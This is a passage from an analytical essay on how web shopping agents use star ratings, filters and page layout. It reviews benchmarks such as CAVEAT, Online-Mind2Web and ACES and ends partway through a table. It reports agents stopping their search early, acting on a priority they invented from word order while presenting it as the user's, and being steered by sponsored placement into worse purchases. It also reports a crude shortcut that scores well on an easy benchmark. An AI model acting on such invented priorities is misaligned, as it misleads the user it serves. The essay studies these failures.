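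Other ways of choosing put the 0.56 in perspective:

| How the agent chooses among 20 cafés (*r* = 0.3) | Pages it reads to judge fit | Expected fit |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0 | 0 |
| Highest rating | 0 | 0.56 |
| Better fit of two random cafés | 2 | 0.56 |
| Best fit of five random cafés | 5 | 1.16 |
| Best fit of the five highest rated | 5 | About 1.5 |
| Best fit of all 20 | 20 | 1.87 |

Ratings are very useful for deciding which pages to open. An agent that reads the pages of the five highest-rated cafés gets about four-fifths of the possible gain with a quarter of the reading. This is the best argument for filtering by rating, but it only applies if the agent then reads the pages. Simply taking the top-rated café is no better than opening two cafés at random and keeping the more traditional one.

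The calculation so far assumes that the user cares only about the stated priority, which understates the case for filtering. Suppose instead that the user cares equally about tradition and the rating. With *r* still at 0.3, the correlation between the rating and the user's overall satisfaction is √((1 + *r*)/2) = 0.81, so choosing the top-rated café captures 81% of the achievable gain, a good result for a method that requires reading no pages. If tradition matters three times as much as the rating, the share falls to 55%.

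Nobody seems to have measured the correlation *r* between café ratings and tradition. If long-established cafés tend to get lower ratings, *r* is negative, and the top-rated café is a worse choice than a random one for a user who cares only about tradition.

### How well ratings track quality

In *Navigating by the Stars* (2016), De Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein tested how well ratings reflect quality by comparing Amazon ratings with scores from Consumer Reports, an American organisation that tests products, for 1,272 products in 120 categories. The average correlation was about 0.18. Ratings also didn't predict resale prices. Expensive products and premium brands got higher ratings than their test scores justified, which works against a user whose stated priority is to save money. Shoppers nevertheless relied heavily on the average rating to judge quality, and didn't discount it enough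 when it came from only a few reviews.

A plain four-star filter ignores the number of reviews, which an agent can easily check because it is usually next to the stars. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 stars, an average based on 12 reviews has a standard error of about 0.35 stars, and one based on 900 reviews has a standard error of 0.04. A café with 4.7 stars from 12 reviews may therefore easily be worse than one with 4.5 stars from 900.

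The *Journal of Consumer Research* published several replies alongside the paper. Winer and Fader questioned whether the low correlations were surprising or important, since buyers and product testers judge different things. Simonson objected to treating test scores as the standard for what shoppers should want, and argued that reviews can still be a better guide than the brand names and advertising people would otherwise rely on. Both points seem partly right. A buyer may love a blender for its colour, which laboratory tests don't score.

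Ratings may be a better guide to cafés than to car seats, because cafés have no equivalent of Consumer Reports and taste matters more for coffee. But the correlation of 0.18 is a reason not to treat the rating as quality itself. Suppose the user cares equally about tradition and coffee quality, the two are unrelated, and the rating has a correlation of 0.3 with tradition and 0.18 with quality. The top-rated café then captures (0.3 + 0.18)/√2, or about 34%, of the achievable gain, rather than 81%.

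### Benchmarks that reward filtering

Developers who test web agents generally treat filtering as a skill. In *An Illusion of Progress*, people judged six agents on Online-Mind2Web's tasks, which cover 136 real websites. Operator did best, completing 61.3% of the tasks. Filter and sorting errors made up 57.7% of its failures, or roughly 67 tasks, compared with 19.6% for navigation errors. The filter and sorting errors included choosing the wrong filter or range and not using a filter at all. Still, one of Operator's advantages was that it used filters better than the weaker agents, which relied more on broad keyword searches.

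The benchmark's automatic grader requires the agent's filters to match the user's stated limits. If the user's limit is $50 and the agent filters for products under $25, the agent fails. If the agent applies the right filter and the site finds nothing, it can still pass. These rules are reasonable for testing whether an agent can operate a website, but a user might be dissatisfied with an empty results page.

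The same researchers also tested a much cruder shortcut, an agent that wrote one Google query, opened a result and checked whether the answer was there, without doing anything else on the site. The agent solved 51% of a 100-task sample from WebVoyager, a popular earlier benchmark on which developers had reported success rates near 90%. It solved 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web, including nearly half of the easy tasks but only 3% of the hard ones.

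This partly supports the view that shortcuts are sensible, since a method that solves half the tasks with so little effort is an excellent one to try first. It also shows that a high score on easy tasks is weak evidence that an agent can do more when the shortcut fails.

In *DeepShop*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made ratings part of the request. They started with real shopping queries and had GPT-4o add requirements, which could include a minimum rating of 4.5 stars, at least 500 reviews, or sorting by highest user rating. They graded product attributes, filters and sorting separately on 150 queries. Browser-use, the best of the four browser agents overall, met 34% of the filter requirements and 31% of the sorting requirements. Some failures had simple causes, such as an agent being unable to drag a price slider or overlooking a small sorting menu.

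In the AdaptArena benchmark, Shin and colleagues defined some of their users' preferences as settings on the page, such as sorting by ascending price or narrowing health products to one category. The agents almost never inferred these from past browsing. On tasks with a single preference, three of the models acted in line with the user's filtering preference 3.3% of the time and the sorting preference 1.7% of the time, compared with 75% for the user's location. Across all 480 tasks, the best agent succeeded 15.62% of the time, but 82.92% when the researchers told it the relevant preference.

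These results make it hard to argue that agents filter too much in general, because on many tasks they filter too little or for the wrong thing. But all three benchmarks count a filter as correct only when the user's request or history calls for it. A high score therefore shows that an agent can use a rating filter when the user wants one, but gives no evidence that a rating filter is a good response to "I value tradition."

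### The user asked for something else

The most serious objection to this view is that the user named a priority other than the rating. A defender can reply that people don't mention requirements they consider obvious. Someone who asks for a traditional café doesn't add that the coffee should be drinkable. A good human assistant would avoid a two-star café without being told to, and an agent should too.

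That reply justifies a low threshold, but it's a much weaker defence of choosing the highest rating, because a user who doesn't mention quality will probably accept ordinary quality. In the example of the five cafés, the most traditional one had 3.9 stars, which doesn't suggest that its coffee was undrinkable. An agent could exclude places below 3.5, say, and then judge the rest by how traditional they are.

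Anyone can tick a rating filter, so an agent that does it saves the user only one click. The user mentioned tradition, and can't easily find out which of 20 cafés has been in the same family since 1961, so an agent can be most useful by checking that. If it sorts by stars instead, the user's stated priority has no effect on the result.

When Shin and colleagues gave agents a user's complete list of 12 preferences, the best success rate was 68.33%, compared with 82.92% for agents given only the relevant preference. One agent looking for a USB mouse ignored the user's preference for gaming products and used a generic filtering rule instead. Another correctly looked for European blue cheese, but then applied an unrelated sorting preference and chose the wrong product. Both agents had the information they needed, so the argument that users probably care about other things too doesn't justify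 every extra filter.

### Asking the user

An agent that doesn't know how much the rating matters could ask the user, but asking takes up time the agent is supposed to save. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this trade-off in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, using eight models, including GPT-6-Astra and Grok-4.6, on customer service and shopping tasks. Simulated users began with a vague request and gave details only when asked.

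Each question used between one and three units of the user's attention, and more if it was hard to read or the agent could have found the answer itself. Asking for a shopper's size is worthwhile when the shopper hasn't mentioned it, unlike asking for a price that is on the product page.

Limiting agents to one, two or three questions reduced the attention that questions required by 73%, 52% and 36%, respectively. The agents kept 86% to 94% of the score they got with unlimited questions, but much of that score didn't depend on asking. One question kept 49% of the improvement that came from asking, two kept 71% and three kept 80%. The result for one question is encouraging for a task as small as choosing a café.

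Some models asked much better questions than others. On telecom support tasks without a limit, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions on average and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9.

Shopping tasks were harder. Each simulated shopper withheld about seven requirements, such as a package size or a price limit, and even agents allowed unlimited questions learned only 31.1% of them. Zhang and colleagues also tried having agents review each question before asking it. On shopping tasks, the agents sometimes rejected a useful question because they mistook the options listed on a product page for preferences the user had already expressed. This resembles the rating filter problem, in which the agent also treats something the site offers as something the user wants.

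The simulated shoppers always knew the answer when an agent asked the right question, but real shoppers often don't, according to Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) in *Beyond expert users*. They asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater they were imagining buying, and every participant needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature. People could state a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation.

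The researchers then built a benchmark in which simulated shoppers start with few preferences and form more as the agent shows or explains things. After a conversation of up to five turns, the agent recommends five items and the shopper picks one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it had all the preferences at the start, but the shopper ended up with the right item only 27.6% of the time after a conversation. None of the five models got above 56% in any of the three product areas. The models asked many questions and showed examples, but they didn't explain technical features unprompted. A fifth of GPT-5.2's questions asked users to confirm things they had already said.

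"How important are ratings to you?" is therefore probably a poor question, because most people would say "fairly important" and the agent would learn little. The agent would do better to say that the oldest café is family-run and has 3.9 stars, that another dates from 1988 and has 4.1, and to ask which sounds better. The user can answer that quickly, but the agent has to read both cafés' pages before asking.

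## The view that page layout and early stopping decide the choice

In the example of the five cafés, the agent would have recommended Halo Coffee even without the star filter. According to the third view, many real runs work like this. The site sets the order of the results, the agent stops soon after it finds an acceptable one, and the rating has little effect on the choice.

Researchers can test this view directly by rearranging a shop's pages without changing the user's request or the products. Li and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research did so in September 2026 with a benchmark called CAVEAT.

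### The same shop with two layouts

CAVEAT consists of nine simulated marketplaces, including a general shop, a grocery service and a site for short-term lets. An agent gets a request, then searches, compares and pays on its own. Each request combines hard requirements with comparative preferences. Exactly one product in each catalogue meets all the requirements and is best on every preference, so the agent never has to trade one preference against another, and the researchers can score a run by checking whether it bought that product.

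The catalogue also includes near misses. Suppose the user wants a laptop under $1,000 that is as light as possible and has the longest possible battery life. One laptop might be lighter than the right one but cost $1,150. Another might cost $800 but weigh more. An agent that sorts by weight and picks the first result would choose the $1,150 laptop.

An agent can still solve such a task quickly if the shop has the right controls. After it filters for every requirement, sorting by any one of the preferences brings the right product to the top. So the benchmark penalises agents for using one control without checking the other criteria, not for using filters as such.

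Each task has two versions. In the matched control, the shop shows its products without favouring any. In the steered version, it promotes a few products that the researchers picked at random, never including the best one. The request, the products and the prices stay the same. If *R*₀ is the share of control runs that end with the best purchase and *R*₁ is the share of steered runs that do, the effect of the layout is

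Δ = *R*₀ − *R*₁

An agent that is simply bad at shopping fails in both versions, so its Δ is small.

In the steered shop, every price and product detail is accurate, and the agent can find them all before paying. Agents had 250 steps available and used far fewer. No run reached the limit, so every run ended because the agent decided to stop.

### How much the layout changed

Li and colleagues first tested five models on 52 tasks, with about 70 products per task and three runs of each version of a task. The models bought the best product in 78.6% of control runs and 17.3% of steered runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, was affected least. At low reasoning effort, its rate fell from 91.0% to 53.8%.

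These five models ran on Browser-use, which three of the four agents in the café study also used. Its efficiency instructions might encourage an agent to stop early, but they can't be the only cause, because Fara1.5-27B, a model built for operating computers, ran in its own software and still fell from 81.7% to 3.3% in the general shop.

Most of the failed runs ended with a product the layout favoured. Agents bought one of the six favoured products 1.3% of the time in the control and 62.8% of the time when the shop promoted them. With the promotion, Grok 4.3 bought one in 91.7% of its runs.

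These purchases weren't nearly as good as the best one, either. The researchers scored each purchase from 0 to 1, giving 0 to any product that broke a requirement. For the rest, they rated the product on each preference from 0 (barely acceptable) to 1 (the best available), then averaged the squares of those ratings. The wrong purchases in steered shops averaged about 0.11, which is what a product would score if it got a third of the way on each preference. Most of them would be hard to defend as good enough.

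The most extreme result comes from five tasks with 2,112 products each, spread over 88 pages. GPT-5.6 Sol at high reasoning effort bought the best product in 90.0% of control runs and 0.0% of steered runs. In all 50 steered runs, it stopped on the first page and bought a product that met the requirements but wasn't the best.

The best product wasn't on the first page of either version, yet the agent usually found it in the control version. Its absence from the first page therefore doesn't by itself explain why the agent failed in the steered version. Something about the steered first page made the agent stop looking, but Li and colleagues switched on all the steering at once in these large catalogues, so we can't tell from the experiment what it was.

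The numbers also aren't estimates of how often agents make bad purchases on real sites. A real shop may promote products because they sell well, and some of those will suit the user. The researchers describe their benchmark as a stress test. They chose the promoted products at random but never included the best one, so the interests of the shop and the user always conflicted.

### Position matters more than badges

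The steering takes eight forms, all common on real shopping sites. Li and colleagues switched them on one at a time in the general shop to separate their effects. They ran 20 tasks three times each, using GPT-5.6 Sol at low effort.

| Steering | What the shop does | Best purchases out of 60 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Favours no product | 60 | |
| Sponsored placement | Puts favoured products in labelled slots near the top | 38 | 36.7 |
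| Preferential ranking | Lists favoured products first by default | 45 | 25.0 |
| Drip pricing | Shows a base price in the results and the full price on the product page | 50 | 16.7 |
| Defaults and bundling | Preselects add-ons or upgrades | 54 | 10.0 |
| Promotional framing | Adds discount badges and reference prices | 56 | 6.7 |
| Friction | Adds steps to reach other products or undo a default | 57 | 5.0 |
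| Trust signals | Adds badges and displays ratings more prominently | 58 | 3.3 |
| Scarcity and social proof | Adds low-stock and popularity labels | 59 | 1.7 |
| All eight | Does all of the above | 31 | 48.3 |

The two largest drops come from changing which products appear first. The separate drops add up to about 105 points, but all eight changes together produce a drop of only 48.3, so they must largely affect the same runs.

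Optimal purchasing was 3.3 points lower with prominent ratings and badges, a difference of two runs out of 60 that could easily be due to chance. If two of the 120 runs with and without trust signals had been bound to fail regardless of the shop's design, both would have fallen in the trust-signal group about a quarter of the time. With no failures in the control, a group of 60 needs at least six failures to reach the usual 5% significance threshold, even if we treat repeated runs of the same task as independent. Only the first four rows of steering have that many. Li and colleagues write that every mechanism reduces optimal purchasing on its own, but the other four rows have too few failures to establish this. Ratings and badges may still have a modest effect, since two failures in 60 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 11.5%.

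A capable model could identify what to look for, and making the stars on the wrong products more conspicuous hardly changed what it bought, but moving products up the page changed its purchases a great deal. These results count against the view that ratings are the main problem.

But the experiment kept each product's rating the same in both versions of the shop and only made some products easier to notice. The researchers picked those products at random, so these weren't necessarily the highest rated. A test of whether agents choose by rating would have to give the same product 3.9 stars in some runs and 4.7 in others.

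The requests also gave the agent little reason to rely on ratings, because every criterion corresponded to something that the shop displayed, such as a price or a weight. A user who asks for the lightest laptop has told the agent which number to compare. An agent is most likely to use a star rating as a proxy when it has no obvious number to look up, as when a user says "I value tradition." CAVEAT therefore provides good evidence about concrete preferences but almost none about broad values.

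This view casts some doubt on how to interpret the older café runs. GPT-4o, one of the agents in that study, never bought the best product in the steered general shop. It bought a promoted product in 90.0% of runs, while a random choice among the roughly 70 products would have picked one of the six promoted ones about 9% of the time. The agent that filtered cafés by stars also took the top result, so it might have picked the same café without the filter. Finding out would require repeating the run with the results shuffled.

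### Stopping too soon

Li and colleagues read 200 randomly chosen runs to see where agents went wrong, then designed experiments around the faults they found. They call the most important fault premature search closure. Agents in failed runs often compared only a few visible products before buying one that met the requirements. Agents frequently wrote that they had searched enough in both failed and successful runs, so the remark does little to distinguish the two.

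In the experiment, the researchers moved one inferior product from its normal position to a sponsored slot near the top and changed nothing else.

| Position of the inferior product | Runs that visited it | Runs that bought it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 45 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Sponsored slot | 60 of 60 | 48 of 60 |

Visibility alone can't explain this. When the product was in its normal place, agents looked at it in three-quarters of the runs and turned it down every time. Li and colleagues conclude that prominence changes how agents treat a product after they see it.

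The agent might buy the sponsored product because it takes the sponsored slot as a sign of quality. Or it might judge the product as it did before, but stop looking before it opens the page of a better one. The second explanation fits better with the small effect of badges, since an agent that trusted the shop's endorsements should have responded to those too. Counting how many other products the agent had opened before it bought the sponsored one would help show which explanation is right.

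The stopping rule for a rational search does not work here because three acceptable kettles at the top of a sponsored list are poor evidence about the other 67.

Agents can also stop too early when nobody is steering them. *Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task to buy a brightening gel cream, preferably the cheapest. Under the task's rules, agents had to compare all the candidates and not pick the first one they saw. GPT-5-mini searched, opened the first result and bought it for $19.99. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash opened the same product, went back to look at others, and bought the fifth option for $13.45.

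He et al. describe GPT-5-mini's behaviour as satisficing, which is generous, because the agent needed at least one other price to know whether a product was the cheapest. The researchers chose this run as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the behaviour occurs. Across 150 tasks that each involved buying six compatible products, GPT-5-mini completed 1% and the other two models 12% each, but an agent could also fail these tasks by forgetting an earlier purchase.

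In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026) built ten websites that automatically record how much an agent has seen when it stops. Many of their 1,800 tasks contain decoys that match the target in the results list and differ from it only on their own pages, much as a café's founding year may appear only on the café's page. For each run, the researchers calculated the share of relevant facts that had appeared on the agent's screen.

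| Agent | Tasks completed | Relevant facts seen | Actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fara-7B | 35.7% | 76.4% | 18.9 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 37.1% | 80.3% | 35.0 |
| OpenAI's agent with GPT-5.4 | 82.7% | 96.8% | 19.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.3% | 96.3% | 14.3 |

Fara-7B saw the least of the six agents in the study and tended to commit earlier than OpenAI's agent. UI-TARS took almost twice as many actions as Fara but saw little more and completed about as many tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the fewest actions and saw nearly everything. So the length of a run is a poor measure of how carefully the agent looked, which is another reason to give little weight to the weak correlation between steps and alignment in the café study.

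Chung and colleagues also compared failed and successful runs of the same task, looking for the last point both had reached. If the failed run committed there and the successful one kept searching, they labelled it a premature commit. Other failed runs continued past the point where they should have finished, or opened the wrong item's page. A generally thorough agent can therefore still fail, and early stopping is only one of the faults to fix.

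On live websites, some gaps in an agent's search come from failing to get information rather than from a decision to ignore it. An agent that seems to ignore a price, for example, may have failed to load it. In *AgenticShop*, Kim, Heo and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find products for users with detailed shopping profiles. The agents struggled to take price and reviews into account, largely because they handled changing page content badly and had trouble finding products with enough reviews.

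### A priority from word order

An agent can also go wrong when it compares the few candidates it has found. Li and colleagues noticed agents restating a user's preferences correctly and then ranking products as though one preference mattered more, which they call objective drift.

To find out where the extra priority came from, the researchers changed only the order in which a request mentioned two preferences, such as low weight and long battery life for laptops. GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort did five tasks from the large catalogues, ten times with each order. It never found the best product and never got past the third of the 88 pages. Of the products it inspected, it bought the one that was best on the first-mentioned preference in 45 of 50 runs with one order and 41 of 50 with the other. In its explanations, it wrote that the user wanted to prioritise the preference mentioned first.

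Some people would read the request the same way, since we often mention the most important thing first. But the agent stated this plausible guess as a fact and gave the user no chance to correct it.

The agent also had no need to guess, because the best product in each catalogue beat every other acceptable product on both preferences. If it had searched further, it could have found a laptop with both the lowest weight and the longest battery life. It faced a trade-off only because it had stopped on one of the first three pages.

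Objective drift is the result in CAVEAT that comes closest to the first view, that the filter replaces the user's priority. A recent and capable model repeated the user's request accurately, then acted on a different priority that came from the user's own sentence. If even word order can set a priority, star ratings might too, but Li and colleagues didn't test that.

### Buying before the facts are settled

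Li and colleagues identified 23 runs in which the agent found the right product and then rejected it because it misread, forgot or misjudged a fact. Most often, it confused the list price with the price the user would pay. The 23 runs came from 19 combinations of model, task and version. In 13 of these combinations, the same model got the fact right on another attempt and succeeded, so it was able to do the task but didn't check reliably.

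A shop can exploit this without lying by showing a fact late. In the drip-pricing experiment, the search results showed the true price of a basic configuration, and the product page showed the price of the configuration the user needed. At low reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle-sized GPT-5.6 model, bought the wrong product in 35 of 60 runs, always the one with the delayed price. GPT-5.6 Sol missed the best product in 10 of 60 runs under the same conditions.

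The researchers call this "premature commitment with unresolved evidence." An agent would make the same mistake if it took a missing "family-owned" badge as proof that a café isn't family-owned, when opening another page would settle the question.

### Size, colour and place on the page

CAVEAT's steering mostly changes the order of the page, its labels and when facts appear. In *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?* (2026), Yu, Yu and colleagues investigated whether agents also respond to visual design. They saved pages from Amazon, eBay, Booking, Expedia and the news site NPR, and made 48 variants of each by changing the first item's background, text styling, size, sharpness or position, but not what it said.

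Four agents then had to find the "best" laptop, hotel or other item on the page, 50 times for each variant. The prompt didn't define "best". This table shows how often each agent clicked the altered item, averaged over the five sites.

| Agent | Unchanged | Most-clicked variant | Moved to last place |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's computer-use agent | 36% | 50% (orange background) | 1% |
| UI-TARS 7B | 26% | 41% (24-pixel text) | 11% |
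| Qwen3-VL 8B | 32% | 68% (item enlarged by half) | 12% |
| GLM-4.1V 9B | 28% | 77% (green background) | 3% |

The largest of 48 results is usually partly luck, so the third column overstates the effect a designer could expect. A coloured background raised clicks by 11.7 percentage points on average, but it could also lower them. GLM clicked the item in 77% of runs with a green background and in 6% with one shade of purple.

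The agents' written remarks suggest that colour and position affect them differently. Each agent had to begin every step by describing the items on the screen, so the researchers could check whether it had mentioned the altered item. OpenAI's agent mentioned the item in 65% of runs when it was unchanged and 67% when it had an orange background, but clicked it much more often when the background was orange. The colour therefore seems to have affected whether the agent chose the item more than whether it noticed it. When the item was in last place, the agent mentioned it in only 15% of runs, probably because it had stopped before scrolling that far.

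Yu and colleagues conclude that background colour, item size, position and the sharpness of the whole item have strong effects, while fonts and text colour matter little. Their significance tests support this only in part. Moving the item to last place and giving it an orange background each had clear effects across agents and sites (p < 0.001 for both). Enlarging it by half narrowly missed significance (p = 0.08), whereas one text colour, which they count as a minor influence, was significant (p = 0.001). With 48 variants, one would expect two or three significant results by chance, so the finding about last place is the most trustworthy, because moving the item there has a large effect on every agent.

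Blurring an item's picture made little difference, but blurring the whole item, including its text, nearly eliminated clicks in some cases. The agents evidently relied on the text, which would include the price and the rating. The study did not change either of these.

The users in this study had no stated priority for the colours to override. Three of the agents were much smaller than most of the models in CAVEAT. An agent that works only from a text outline of the page can't see an orange background, although it will still read the list from the top.

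### Why agents might not look further

An agent may stop early because its training contained hardly any examples of looking further. In *Clearing the Fog*, Guan, Huang and colleagues (2026) counted the actions in a set of human demonstrations from WebShop, a simulated shop long used for training. Going to the next page, going back and returning to the start made up about 0.1% of the actions. People who record demonstrations usually show the route that worked, so a model trained on them gets few examples of dead ends.

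A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on such demonstrations never took any of these actions in the tests. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and learns from the reward, can't teach a model that the second page is worth opening if the model never opens it. Across three methods, it raised the share to only 1.04% at most.

This is a plausible cause for small models trained this way. It's harder to say whether it applies to GPT-5.6 or Claude, because their training data isn't public. GPT-5.6 Sol can search a large catalogue, since it found the best product in 90% of control runs.

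Guan and colleagues then trained the same Llama model on runs that included detours. On 198 WebShop tasks, its average reward was 0.72, slightly higher than the 0.70 for an agent trained by one of the older methods, but it took about a third more steps (5.4 instead of 4.1). The gains were larger on tasks where the older agent had done badly (from 0.23 to 0.45), and the new agent did worse on tasks where the older one had been perfect (from 1.00 to 0.89). Part of both changes is regression to the mean, since the researchers sorted the tasks by the older agent's own scores. Even so, it makes sense that a longer search would help mainly when the first page doesn't have what the user wants.

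### What makes agents choose better

More reasoning helps some models a lot. In CAVEAT's steered general shop, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product in 51.7% of runs at low reasoning effort and 90.0% at high effort. GPT-5.5 went from 11.7% at low effort to 50.0% at medium, then stayed about the same at 48.3%. Newer and larger models also did better. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 never bought the best product. At low effort, GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest of its generation, also never bought it, while Terra reached 11.7%.

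These catalogues had about 70 products. With 2,112 products, high effort didn't help GPT-5.6 Sol at all. The agent can't learn what is on the second page by reasoning more carefully about the first.

An obvious remedy is to tell the agent to keep looking. In a long passage added to the system prompt, Li and colleagues told the agent to preserve only the user's stated priorities, to avoid committing to the first acceptable option, and to inspect every option if the set was finite. They compared this prompt with a more structured method with similar instructions and two additional parts.

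The first part is a task specification. Before the agent starts browsing, the model turns the request into a list of requirements, preferences and any priorities the user explicitly stated. The list doesn't change during the run. The second part is a verification tool, which the agent can call before it buys. To get approval, the agent has to show that it has covered all the options, for instance by quoting the total number of results or going through every page. It also has to say which products it ruled out and why, and it can't treat an unknown fact as favourable.

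| Method | GPT-5.6 Terra, low effort, about 70 products | GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort, 2,112 products | Steps relative to Browser-use alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser-use alone | 11.7% | 0.0% | 1.0 |
| With instructions in the prompt | 30.0% | 13.3% | 1.9 |
| With specification and verification tool | 66.7% | 80.0% | 2.3 |

The prompted agents took almost twice as many steps as before and still missed the best product most of the time. The structured method took a few more steps and did far better. If the benefit had grown in proportion to the extra steps, the figure in the first column would be about 38% instead of 66.7%, so how the agent used those steps must have mattered.

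The second column is less precise because it rests on only 15 runs per method. The researchers also tested each part separately on those tasks. Agents made the best purchase in 1 of 15 runs with the specification alone and in 10 of 15 with the verification tool alone. This difference is unsurprising, since the tool checks coverage and every failed run on those tasks had stopped on the first page. Sometimes agents searched more widely as soon as they had the tool, before calling it.

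Guan and colleagues found a similar pattern with GPT-4o on WebShop. A prompt that encouraged exploration raised the model's average reward only from 0.58 to 0.59. When the model had a branching record of its attempts, with notes on each, the reward rose to 0.71.

An agent using the structured method can filter the catalogue before going through it, as long as it keeps the same filters until it has seen every page of results. If the user's limit is $1,000, filtering by price removes only products the user has already ruled out. Unless the user asked for four stars, a four-star filter can remove products the user hasn't ruled out.

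Smaller models can't always follow the procedure. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, bought the best product in none of its runs with Browser-use alone and in 4.2% of runs with the specification and tool. Li and colleagues therefore trained a version of it, called CAVEAT-27B, in two stages. First, it learned to imitate successful runs by GPT-5.6 Sol in a separate practice shop. Then it tried laptop tasks in the general shop, and at each point CAVEAT-27B reached, GPT-5.6 Sol supplied the action it would have taken itself. This stage let the smaller model practise recovering from its own mistakes, which perfect demonstrations don't include.

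On 16 tasks with other kinds of products, the trained model scored 22.9% with the specification and tool (11 of 48 runs), up from 2 runs before training. That is still less than half of what GPT-5.6 Sol scored at low effort with no help.

It isn't clear how well a fixed specification and a verification tool would work for a user who values tradition. The tool rules out a product if it breaks a requirement, or if another acceptable product is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Products can be compared this way on price and weight. To compare them on tradition, the specification would first have to say what counts as evidence of it, and the user might disagree with that choice. Still, the agent that filtered cafés by star rating had already written a suitable plan. A fixed specification would at least have kept that plan available to the agent, and the tool could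 have required it to open the cafés' pages before choosing one.

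## How much ratings weigh, and whether instructions change that

CAVEAT never varied a product's rating, but another experiment did. In that experiment, agents weighed ratings heavily when the user stated no priority, and far less after a single sentence about price.

### Randomizing the stars

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) used a mock shop called ACES, which displays eight products in two rows of four. All the information is on one page, so the agent doesn't need to scroll or open product pages. It receives a screenshot and a request, such as to find a good stapler for someone who hasn't named any requirements, and picks one product.

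The researchers took Amazon listings for eight kinds of product and generated 500 versions of the page for each kind. They randomly varied each product's position, badges, price, rating and number of reviews. A product originally rated 4.5 stars could show any rating from 4.1 to 4.9. Because these changes were random, agents that chose a product more often at 4.9 stars were responding to the rating, not to differences in product quality.

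To separate the effect of ratings from everything else, they fitted a conditional logit model, which economists often use to analyze choices among several options. It gives each product *j* a score. For Claude Sonnet 4, the score was

*U*ⱼ = 4.913 × ratingⱼ − 1.623 × ln(priceⱼ) + … + *θ*ⱼ

The dots stand for position, badges and number of reviews, and *θ*ⱼ is the product's general appeal. The probability that the agent picks product *j* is

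*P*(*j*) = exp(*U*ⱼ) / (exp(*U*₁) + … + exp(*U*₈))

For Claude, an extra 0.1 stars adds 0.4913 to a product's score, which multiplies exp(*U*ⱼ) by about 1.63. If Claude picks a product 10% of the time, the product's odds are 1 to 9, or 0.111. The extra 0.1 stars raises those odds to 0.111 × 1.63 = 0.182, and the probability to 0.182/1.182 = 15.4%. The same change raises the probability from 10% to 20.3% with GPT-4.1 and to 16.0% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

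By the same calculation, an extra half star would take a product from 10% to about 56% with Claude Sonnet 4. People seem to respond much less. Cherep and colleagues cite a field experiment on Wayfair, a furniture site, in which an extra half star raised sales by about 5%. The comparison is rough, since visitors to a real shop may not notice the rating or buy anything.

Dividing one coefficient by another shows how the agents traded ratings against other cues. Moving a product from the bottom row to the top affected Claude Sonnet 4's choices as much as raising its rating by a quarter of a star. The same move was worth 0.13 stars for GPT-4.1 and 0.06 for Gemini. The shop's "Overall Pick" badge was worth 0.10 to 0.35 stars, depending on the model.

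In these results, ratings had a large effect even though the agent could see every option, which is evidence against the view that layout and early stopping decide the outcome. Position also mattered, even on a page that fitted in one screenshot, so early stopping can't be the only reason agents favor the top. When Allouah and colleagues replaced the screenshot with a plain text list, position still mattered and the effect of ratings grew. With Claude Sonnet 4, an extra 0.1 stars raised a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to 22.7%.

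The view that filtering by rating is sensible fits these results better. An agent that knows only that someone wants a good stapler has little other information to use. The size of the effect is harder to defend, because a difference of 0.1 stars can easily be noise when a product has few reviews. The agents did prefer products with more reviews, but the model adds the effects of rating and review count separately, so it can't show whether an agent gave a rating less weight when it was based on few reviews.

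The main experiments covered only those three models, without extended reasoning, and a model update can change the results. The preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly disfavored the top row, while the final version clearly favored it. On a later poster for the same project, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues include Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview and report that models still prefer higher-rated products, but they don't give the size of the effect. Those models are also about a year old.

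### A tenth of a star as a tiebreaker

In a simpler test, Allouah and colleagues showed agents eight products that were identical except that one was rated 0.1 stars higher. An agent choosing at random would miss the higher-rated product 87.5% of the time. GPT-4o missed it 71.7% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 28.7%, and GPT-4.1 15.1%. The two Gemini Flash models never missed it.

Some agents said that the products were all the same. Others noticed the higher rating but dismissed it as insignificant or as a display error. Agents made fewer mistakes when the ratings varied more. With random ratings between 3.0 and 4.5, GPT-4o missed the highest-rated product 7.3% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 missed it 4.7% of the time.

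Claude Sonnet 4 relied on the rating more in this test than the logit model would predict. If eight products are otherwise equal, the formula gives the higher-rated one a probability of about 1.63/(1.63 + 7), or 19%, but Claude picked it 71.3% of the time. Its misses therefore don't contradict the strong weight it gave to ratings on the varied pages. The weight of a rating depends on what else distinguishes the options, and when nothing else does, even a tiny difference can settle the choice without harm.

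### Seventeen models and thirty people

Cherep and colleagues tested far more models and added a human baseline. In their framework, ABxLab, an agent has two product pages open in separate tabs. It is told to visit both and add the best product to the cart. The researchers used 50 pairs of similar products, with ratings at most 10 percentage points apart and prices at most 50% apart. In some runs, they added a sentence to one of the pages, such as a claim that the product was a best seller. For the human baseline, thirty people each made 50 choices from the same pairs.

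This table shows how many percentage points more often each chooser picked a product with a given advantage. An asterisk marks effects that were not statistically significant.

| Chooser | Higher rated | Cheaper | Viewed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4 Mini | 81.2 | 12.4* | 11.1* |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 16.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | −9.2* |
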